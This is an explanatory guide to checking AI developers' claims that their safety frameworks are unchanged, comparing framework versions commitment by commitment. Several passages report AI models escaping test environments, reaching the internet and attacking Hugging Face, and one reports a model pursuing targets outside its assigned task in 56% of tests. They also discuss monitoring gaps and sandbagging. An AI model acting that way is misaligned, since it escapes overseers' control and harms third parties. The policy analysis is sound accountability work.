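# Checking AI developers' claims that a new capability program leaves safety policy unchanged

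## What a claim of unchanged safety policy covers

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies on how they guard against catastrophes that those systems might cause or help someone cause. They also keep starting capability programs, which are new models, product modes, research efforts or contracts that extend what their systems can do or where people use them. When they announce one, they often say that their safety policy has not changed. This is a continuity claim, a statement that a safety policy, or the practice under it, is the same as before.

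Legislators, customers and journalists often have little to rely on besides the developer's own claim, because they can't see most of the testing. They can still partly check a claim that safety policy is unchanged once they know what it covers. "Safety policy" can refer to any of several documents, and "unchanged" can mean at least four things, so a claim can be true in some senses but not others.

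### What a safety framework contains

A claim of unchanged safety policy usually refers to the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also listed six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. If a company without a framework says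 its policy is unchanged, outsiders have no published text to check the claim against.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), which was still in force in August 2026, is a fairly typical safety policy. It starts by setting two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three areas of capability that OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

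Evaluations establish which level a model has reached. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and, where the results leave doubt, adds slower work such as having human experts try to misuse the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model that lacks its safeguards, and to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

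A commitment is any statement in such a policy that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The strength varies widely within a single document. OpenAI "will" release information on its test results for major deployments, but it brings in outside evaluators only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR found some deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. An unchanged policy at xAI therefore preserves less than one at OpenAI, even if both companies are sincere.

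### Documents that pass for the safety policy

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It gives that model's test results and safeguards, whereas a framework sets out promises about models in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a 1 September post about a model with exceptional hacking ability, summarised the company's tests and left the detail to the system card due at launch. A usage policy lists what people may not do with the product, and it binds the customer, not the developer. OpenAI also has a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

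A developer can move a topic from one of these documents to another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, a ban in its usage rules on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI listed the move in its change log, so this was not a silent change (a material change that the developer leaves out of its own account of a revision). But the claim "our policy on persuasion is the same" could have been true of the usage rules and false of the framework.

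Since 28 May 2026 OpenAI has had two frameworks. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, chiefly California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, although OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. A claim about OpenAI's "safety framework" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which framework it means.

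### Text, reading, practice, protection

Suppose the document is settled. Four things about it can still change independently.

The text is the easiest of the four to check, since anyone with two versions can compare them, but it is also the least informative. A framework may allow a developer to reduce its safeguards without changing the text, and a comparison of versions would not reveal this. For example, under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

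A policy also includes how the developer interprets its wording when a case arrives, and that interpretation can change while the text stays the same. For example, "halt further development" can be read in more than one way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models, a continuing hold on its largest planned run, and smaller-scale training in the meantime. This counts as a halt if "development" means training without the new safeguards, but not if it means all training. It is also arguable whether the duty to halt had begun, since OpenAI was then saying only that Astra might be Critical.

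Practice covers the people, computing power, time and routines used to carry out the text. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the framework but specifies no amount, so the wording would be accurate with a staff of five or five hundred. Practice can also improve while the text stays the same, and a claim of continuity would then be false too. The stricter monitoring that OpenAI described on 18 August uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

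Protection is the degree to which all of this actually lowers the risk, and it depends on the model as much as on the policy. An example with invented numbers shows how it can fall while everything else stands still. A developer's policy demands live monitoring of test runs with internet access and lets sealed-off runs go unwatched. In the first year the developer carries out 10,000 unwatched runs, and in each the model has one chance in 100,000 of finding a way out:

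10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 expected escapes a year

A year later the model is much better at finding flaws in software. Its chance per run is now one in 1,000, and the developer, being busier, carries out 20,000 runs:

20,000 × 1/1,000 = 20 expected escapes a year

The expected number of escapes has risen 200-fold, even though nobody has edited the policy, reinterpreted it or cut the staff who apply it. That figure doesn't include the extra damage a model that is better at hacking can do once it escapes.

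Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. During testing, OpenAI models broke out of their environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI tools. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It widened the monitoring and wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". So OpenAI judged its existing framework too narrow for the models it was about to build.

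In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached one. Eleven days later it had still not updated the framework. An announcement in mid-August that the framework was word for word the same would have been true, but it would have been bad news because the expected update was missing. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the written safety arguments it now wanted before continuing large training runs.

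Greater capability does not always mean less protection, because protection also depends on how a model behaves. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets just outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra, which is better at hacking, did so in none. The policy's text cannot show whether protection has risen or fallen, so it has to be measured.

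### Writing the claim down

Checking a claim begins with recording its exact words, who said them, when, and about what, because a paraphrase tends to lose important wording. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI did not publish that designation itself until 1 September. Someone relying on the news story would count time under the halting clause from two weeks before OpenAI's own designation.

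The next step is to split the statement into separate claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false, and to write beside each one what would show it to be false. Sentences that nothing could refute can be dropped. One example is "we remain deeply committed to safety", which a developer could say just as easily whether or not it were true. What remains is usually shorter and narrower than the announcement suggested.

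### The Preparedness team in August 2026

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's account of that report in The Next Web, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and its work had been divided by subject among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

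The denial comes from an unnamed spokesperson. It covers the existence of one team and the reporting line of its subject leaders, but not headcount, budget, authority or the wording of the framework. The article also says that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. That sentence is outside the quotation marks and follows the words "Engadget understands", so the record should attribute it to Engadget rather than to the spokesperson.

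| Proposition | Who asserts it | Standing | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July | Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | In dispute | Members still working together in a unit of that name |
| Separate leaders answer for separate subjects | Both | Agreed | One person still running the assessments in every subject |
| Those leaders all report to Saachi Jain | OpenAI | Uncontested | A subject leader with a different superior |
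| Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness | Engadget | Uncontested | Evidence that Scandinaro still holds the post |
| Nothing else about the team changed | Engadget | At odds with the Financial Times | A member who changed manager or duties that summer |
| The framework's text stayed the same through the reorganisation | Nobody | Not raised | A version from those weeks with different wording |
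| The assessments are as thorough as before | Nobody | Not raised | Fewer staff, shorter tests or a missing report |

The remaining dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest, and it may be partly about words. If a dozen people who used to share a manager now work under three subject leaders with a common superior, one honest observer could say that the team is gone and another that it has a new structure. Constantin treats the assignment of work to senior staff within existing teams as "not in dispute". That goes a little further than the spokesperson, who named the subjects and the common superior but did not say which teams the leaders sit in. The split by subject can safely be treated as agreed.

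The number of articles should not settle the matter either, because everything in circulation comes from two sources, the Financial Times and OpenAI. Engadget and The Next Web both repeated the Financial Times report, then updated their stories after hearing from OpenAI. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information, and Constantin conceded that The Next Web should have sought comment before publishing, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two retellings also differ on a fact that matters for resources. Engadget described OpenAI as explaining "staff cuts", while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

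The dispute has little to do with the written safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership, a board committee and "the safety organization leader", but none to a Preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore have dissolved the team without breaking a written commitment, and a comparison of the framework's versions would have shown no change. The departure of the previous head of safety is more relevant to the policy because that post appears in the text. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role.

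The dispute is about practice, where it has some substance. In the original article, Constantin worried about losing any single team that "holds the whole picture". OpenAI's own framework gives a reason to want such a team. A model good enough at hacking to get past sandboxes and monitors could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk, so a cybersecurity finding also matters to the biology and self-improvement leaders. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can see all three areas. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, a summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He may well be right, and his argument is a reason to expect the new arrangement to work,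 but in making it he also concedes that the arrangement is new.

The press coverage missed a gap in the denial. The three subjects the spokesperson mentioned are exactly the framework's three tracked areas. The framework also lists five "Research Categories", risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet apply thresholds to, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. Models that break out of a test environment arguably belong in those categories as much as under cybersecurity. The spokesperson named no leader for the Research Categories, but there may be one, since a two-sentence reply to a reporter could easily leave that out.

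On the day of the denial, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and that it had already tightened its monitoring and security. Anyone who took "we have not disbanded the team" to mean "nothing has changed" was therefore wrong about the company's practice and would soon be wrong about its written policy. The announced changes were towards more caution.

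What remains open goes to the developer as questions, preferably ones with a number, a name, a date or a plain yes or no for an answer. If no reply comes, the question stays open, and the silence is not evidence that the company is hiding something. For OpenAI in August 2026 the list would run roughly as follows:

- How many people worked in the Preparedness team on 1 July and on 18 August, and how many of them changed manager in between?
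- Who holds Dylan Scandinaro's former post, or has OpenAI abolished it?
- When a result in one subject bears on another, who writes the report that goes to the Safety Advisory Group?
- Who answers for the five Research Categories?
- Does the head of safety also direct model research?
- Will the rewrite cover the Preparedness Framework alone, or the Frontier Governance Framework too?
- Until the new text appears, does every clause of version 2 stay in force, and which kinds of training does OpenAI take "halt further development" to cover?

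## Comparing versions of a published policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations, watching for unforeseen kinds of risk, and sending a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. Dissolving the team would have contradicted that version, but not the 2025 framework that followed it. Someone who reads only the current text can't know that OpenAI once assigned those jobs to a named team.

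Comparing versions needs no cooperation from the developer, but it is easy to get wrong. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive frameworks from seven developers commitment by commitment, and the method works just as well for checking a single announcement from one developer.

### From files to a list of changes

Comparing versions starts with listing every version the developer has published. The sources to check, in order, are the developer's framework page and version history, its announcement posts, and web archive captures. Indexes such as METR's help find candidates, but Zhu never accepted a secondary tracker as the only evidence that a version existed, and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering. Such gaps appear in Meta's frameworks, where the earliest in Zhu's collection is numbered 1.1, and in OpenAI's, which went from "Beta" to 2.

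The list also determines which versions to compare. Checking a claim that nothing has changed since last year's model means comparing the text in force when that model came out with the text in force on the day of the claim. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. Someone who compares only the first and last versions may miss a commitment that the developer dropped and later restored. Small changes may also add up to a large one, which is easy to miss when comparing only consecutive versions.

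Reviewers need to save each file exactly as the developer published it, along with its web address, the date of retrieval and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If two people's hashes match, they have the same document. A different hash doesn't necessarily mean the policy has changed. When OpenAI replaced the PDF of its 2025 framework that June, the hash changed, but Zhu found no change of substance.

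Comparison software needs plain text, so the next step is to extract it from the PDF. Extraction introduces errors often enough that someone should check each apparent difference against the PDF page before counting it.

To trace the commitments, the reader then lists every one in the earlier version and looks in the later version for the passage that governs the same thing. After that, the reader checks the later version for commitments with no counterpart in the earlier one. The order matters because a reader who starts from the new document sees everything the developer added but can easily miss what it left out. Zhu counted present-tense statements of practice (such as "we evaluate") as full-strength commitments and excluded definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests. By these rules, OpenAI's 2023 framework has 41 commitments and Anthropic's first policy has 73, so one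 patient reader can manage either.

Every commitment gets one of six codes:

- **Retained.** It binds in the same way as before, whatever its new number or wording.
- **Strengthened.** It now asks more of the developer or takes effect sooner. In 2023 one route to OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity required a model to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025 "many hardened real-world critical systems" has been enough, which brings the duty to halt development closer.
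- **Weakened.** It asks less. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve.
- **Removed.** It has no counterpart anywhere. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a promise to "maintain a list of capabilities" that might need stronger safeguards, and Zhu found nothing corresponding to it in version 3.0.
- **Relocated.** It survives only in a companion document, or in a part of the framework that merely makes recommendations.
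- **Added.** It is new. OpenAI's 2025 text, for example, has a provision on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in tests.

A new version can also strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. Zhu coded those cases as weakened and flagged them as mixed. This suits a study that needs one code per row, but it biases the count towards weakening. An outsider checking a single announcement can record both changes.

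A reviewer should search the developer's other documents, such as compliance frameworks, roadmaps and usage policies, before recording anything as removed. The dates of those documents matter. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after the 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, so Zhu did not treat it as somewhere the revision could have moved material.

Zhu tested the written rules by giving them to two language models with a sample of fifty commitments. The models' agreement with Zhu on materiality was 0.94 and 1.00, and both scored 0.92 on the six codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. No second person coded the commitments, so agreement between people wasn't tested. The figures are decent evidence that the rules are clear, but much weaker evidence that they make the right distinctions.

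### Which differences count

Most edits to a policy don't affect anything that people rely on. A change is material if it alters any of six aspects of a commitment, and each kind of change has occurred in a real revision.

| What changed | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI, 2023: tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 2025: tracks biological and chemical threats, and moves the other two to a research list |
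| Threshold or trigger | xAI, December 2025: deploys a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of lying | June 2026: applies a "risk acceptance criteria" with no number |
| Responsible actor | Google DeepMind, February 2025: three named councils | September 2025: "appropriate governance function" |
| Strength | Google DeepMind, February 2025: the safety case "will be updated" | September 2025: it "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
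| Disclosure | OpenAI, 2023: reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company | 2025: OpenAI "will release information" on results for major deployments |
| Consequence | Meta, February 2025: "Do not release" a high-risk model | April 2026: "Deploy with mitigations" |

The disclosure example runs towards more openness, and a fair comparison records it with the same care as the losses.

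Zhu used a four-level scale to compare the strength of policy wording. The strongest level includes "must", "will" and plain present-tense statements, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Changing "will" to "commit to" is rewording, but changing it to "aim to" is a material change.

Lists need a separate rule. Zhu treated the items after "including" as part of the commitment, because the policy commits to everything named even if the list isn't complete. Items after "e.g.", "for example" or "such as" only illustrate a rule that would apply without them.

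### Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI development itself. In version 2.0 (February 2025), a model reached the first level if its use resulted in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (September 2025), the phrase became "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

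Zhu coded this as a weakening because the definition lost its numbers. The missing "2x" is the part people notice, but it followed an "e.g.", and on Zhu's own rule an example can go without altering the commitment. Losing the dates matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI progress ran at a pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024, at 2 in 2025 and 2026, and at 2.4 in 2027. The 2027 pace can then look quite different depending on the baseline:

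Against 2020–2024: 2.4 ÷ 1 = 2.4 times as fast

Against the average of 2020–2026: 2.4 ÷ (9/7) ≈ 1.9 times as fast

The same year counts as more than a doubling against the old baseline, but less than a doubling under one reading of the new baseline. If a baseline includes recent acceleration, later acceleration looks smaller by comparison.

The start of the definition also changed. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while version 3.0 covers one that "has been used" to do so. Testers could in principle establish before release that a model can accelerate development, but they can't confirm that it has done so until development has sped up. Google DeepMind may well test in advance anyway, but removing "can or" arguably weakens the threshold more than removing "2x" does.

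### OpenAI's fine-tuned models and outside access

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. In 2023 OpenAI committed to running its risk evaluations "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". The reasoning was that an attacker might retrain the model, so the company should find out beforehand what a retrained version could do.

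In the 2025 version, OpenAI committed to matching its tests to the access it expects outsiders to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. The general promise to finetune models during testing no longer covers those that stay on OpenAI's own servers. A reasonable argument for the change is that users who can't retrain a model can't exploit it that way, though a thief who stole the weights could.

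Under a footnote in the 2025 text, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise, but the footnote concerns which models need additional safeguards, while the promise concerned how to test any model. Zhu found no mention of the footnote in the framework's own change log, which makes it a silent change.

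Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was still glad overall to see the framework updated. OpenAI did weaken the requirement, but Adler's objection slightly overstates the change. The framework still gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do for models whose weights OpenAI releases, and a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model can bring that model back under the framework.

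The other loss is outside access. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The 2025 version omits that sentence, and Zhu first coded the commitment as removed. Zhu changed the code to weakened on re-examination, because the later text still says OpenAI will bring in third parties if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing. The commitment no longer mentions governments, and it now depends on OpenAI's judgement rather than on a model release.

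Neither change settles whether the 2025 framework is worse overall. The ailabwatch review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "clearly better but underspecified", partly because it deals much more fully with misaligned models inside the company. Someone checking a claim of continuity doesn't have to decide whether the framework improved, because an improvement is still a change to the policy.

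### Meta's replaced file

By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the PDF of its framework with another with the same version number, 1.1. Zhu found seven differences between the files and judged two of them material.

Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what the whole framework covers, so the framework no longer applied to models that match the capabilities of existing frontier models without exceeding them. Meta also changed what leads it to withhold a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

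Meta published no account of the replacement. That isn't evidence that Meta wanted to hide it, since companies also replace files to correct spelling. Zhu found nine such replacements across seven developers, and only Meta's made a material difference. But two people could each quote "version 1.1" accurately and disagree about which models it covered, and only the hash or the retrieval date would show them why. That March, Meta could have truthfully said it was still on version 1.1, even though the file had materially changed.

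### Anthropic's security audits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company to developing plans for auditing its security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, a sampling-based check that security controls worked, and periodic testing by "industry-renowned" experts who would try to break in. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, omits this passage and also drops Anthropic's pause commitment.

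Comparing the two policies alone would therefore give the code "removed", which Zhu chose on the first pass. But Anthropic also states in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law, that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", so Zhu changed the code to "relocated".

That code depends on a date that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm. Anthropic issued the first compliance framework in December 2025, two months before it removed the passage from the main policy. Zhu could obtain only the July 2026 version, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them. The changelog lists no revisions to the security section, which suggests that the sentence was there from the start, but the log can't be verified without the earlier texts.

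A commitment's content can also change when it is moved. The new sentence is firmer, since "are regularly tested" ranks higher on the scale than "we expect", but it is much less detailed because it omits the sampling-based check and the standard for outside experts. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes a broader complaint of the same kind, that Anthropic now has a detailed policy without legal force and a vague one with it. When a commitment moves, the comparison needs a second entry for what it gained or lost.

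### What SaferAI found by hand

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the work, so the researchers compared the old and new wording and recorded how each change affected the developer's score.

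xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may also provide" vetted outside experts or government agencies with unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also committed in February to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but by August it wrote that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's marks for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

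Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lost marks for the research threshold and for several other changes. Version 2.0 had two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks, while version 3.0 has one threshold and no numerical benchmarks. Google DeepMind had listed what its monitoring after release would draw on, including attempted misuse and continued testing of safeguards, but replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". The policy also now lets the company consider competitors' models in deployment decisions, by asking how much risk its own model would add to the risk from theirs.

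These are careful readings, and when Zhu later checked nine of the quoted passages against the original files, all nine matched. But the tables list only changes that lowered a score. In his full trace of the same two revisions, Zhu found that each company had weakened, removed or relocated seventeen commitments, but also that xAI had strengthened ten and Google DeepMind seven. xAI's earlier text was a draft, and dropping something from a draft is less serious than withdrawing it from a policy in force.

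Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or the reverse. Some revisions may correct commitments that the company had set badly. They complain that without a change log and reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or retreats from a commitment.

### What the tools catch and miss

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, but readers can make their own from two texts with any word processor. A redline doesn't separate material changes from editorial ones. The redline between Anthropic's versions 3.0 and 3.1 has fifteen marked passages, of which six are editorial and nine amount to five material changes. For two of the five, Anthropic published nothing that states whether the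 commitment became stronger or weaker. If a deleted passage moved to another document, a redline can't show where it went.

Anthropic did not redline its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0. Anthropic (2026) instead published a post that set out "some of the thinking behind the changes". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, provides an independent comparison. Such comparisons, like the developer's own list of changes, are most useful as a check after readers have traced the changes themselves. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's 2025 change log as "incomplete".

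Web archives preserve pages that a developer no longer displays. The Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, supplied fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection, including both of Meta's files labelled 1.1. In a 2025 report carried by KTVZ, CNN used the archive to show that Google had dropped the exclusion of weapons from its AI principles. But an archive holds only the copies its software captured, so it usually shows that a change happened between two dates without giving the exact date. It may also have no copy of a document behind a login or a form.

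The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to their policies, including unannounced ones. Gallagher says it also records broken commitments, so it can alert outsiders to problems that comparing texts would not reveal. But as Zhu points out, Watchtower has no fixed definition of a change and no published check on its reliability, so the number of entries for a company doesn't measure how much its policy changed. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules. Its entries work best as leads to check against the old and new versions of a policy.

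Open Terms Archive records the terms of online services. Its generative AI collection automatically checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what is newsworthy. However, the collection covers rules for using the products, as they apply in the European Union, and goes back only to 11 November 2025. It would help show whether a topic removed from a safety framework had moved to a usage policy, as persuasion did at OpenAI, if the move happened after that date.

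Zhu's released corpus is the best starting point for versions published up to 29 July 2026, the date of its latest document. It contains 43 framework files, counting replacements under the same label, along with companion documents, hashes and a sheet of 710 coded rows with the wording of both versions. It lacks Anthropic's three withdrawn texts. Language models helped with the coding, so anyone relying on a particular row should read both passages and make their own judgment.

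### How comparisons go wrong

Errors in extracting a policy's text can make a comparison show changes that the developer never made. One plain-text extraction of OpenAI's 2023 framework contains the words "Our practical experience with has enabled us to", because the software moved the linked phrases further down. The first PDF of the 2025 framework contains a hidden duplicate of a claim about the model's "value alignment", which makes the claim appear twice in the extracted text. It appears only once in the text of OpenAI's replacement file, so a comparison program would report that OpenAI had deleted a safety claim, although the two pages look the same to a reader.

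Automated monitors are prone to the same error. On 10 July 2026 one of them recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Three months later ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdrew the record because a newer extractor had found the same text in both captures. In September ConductAtlas (2026) logged a revision that consisted of new article teasers on the web page. Its capture held nine sentences, so it is very unlikely to have included the framework itself.

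Unofficial copies can hide real changes between versions. One plain-text copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework carries a warning that it may omit footnotes and tables. OpenAI put its presumption about fine-tuned models in a footnote to the 2025 text, so a copy of that text without footnotes would omit it.

Another common mistake is to read a renumbering or renaming as a removal. Google DeepMind renamed "uplift level 1" to "acceleration level 1", so a search for the old name finds nothing. Even trained readers stop looking too soon. Of the changes that Zhu quotes in full, six were first classified as removals, but a second look showed that three were weakenings and one was a relocation. It helps to search for what the commitment covers, such as evaluations or weights, instead of its heading.

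Readers can misjudge a change to a list if they take "including" to mean "for example". Anthropic expected its security audits "to include" a sampling-based check of controls, so dropping that check is a material change even though some form of independent review remains. Someone who read the listed items as examples would have recorded the change as a rewording.

The hardest error to avoid is assuming that a small change in wording is a small change in policy. In May 2025 Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as "a minor revision" that amended one footnote. The footnote defined which insiders Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had to stop from stealing a model. Previously Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the edit it excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the standard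 no longer covered theft by a sophisticated employee, even one who wasn't working for a government. How many employees that affects depends on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated, which readers can't learn by comparing the two versions.

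## How much developers' change notes leave out

Tracing every commitment by hand takes hours, so most people will instead read the developer's revision account (its published description of what changed) and assume that anything left out is unchanged. Zhu measured how often that assumption fails. Across eight revisions by six developers, someone who read only the accounts would have missed 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one.

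### The revisions and their accounts

For each version of each framework, Zhu collected any changelog, version-history table, redline or announcement post the developer had published about the revision, but excluded remarks employees made in a personal capacity. Seven developers have published at least two labelled versions, which makes nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for the main results. Another five have an official redline, so Zhu left them out of the main count and traced one separately as a check. Zhu did not trace the remaining two, an Anthropic revision from March 2025 and Google DeepMind's first update.

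The coding sheet's 710 rows cover the commitments in the twelve earlier versions and those added in the later versions. Each row for a material change also includes the passage of the account that identifies the change, or a note that Zhu found none.

We counted a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's replacement of "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" is an announced weakening, because Meta listed it in its changelog in those words.

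A change is partly announced if the developer named the commitment, or its class, without giving the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft's changelog has an entry about "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timetable had changed, but not that Microsoft had doubled the gap between reviews.

Everything else is silent. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zhu traced that commitment to a passage in version 2.0 in which Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The account of that revision runs to about 4,700 words, and Zhu found nothing in it about the change. (Anthropic hadn't given up pausing altogether, since version 2.2 still had a narrower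 promise to pause training.)

The test is more lenient to developers than the word "strict" suggests. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Anthropic didn't mention deletion in the announcement post, but did explain that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counted the change as announced because the post identified a class of commitments and the direction of change.

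The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. The eight pairs with an account have 392 material changes, of which 140 are announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent:

Strict rate: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64% (95% interval 59 to 69)

Lenient rate: 118 ÷ 392 = 30% (95% interval 26 to 35)

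The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each change as independent, but one person may have written a whole changelog in an afternoon. The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a developer announces a change to a class of commitments and the coder splits that class into three, the count of missed changes can rise. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section of the document, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

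### Results by developer

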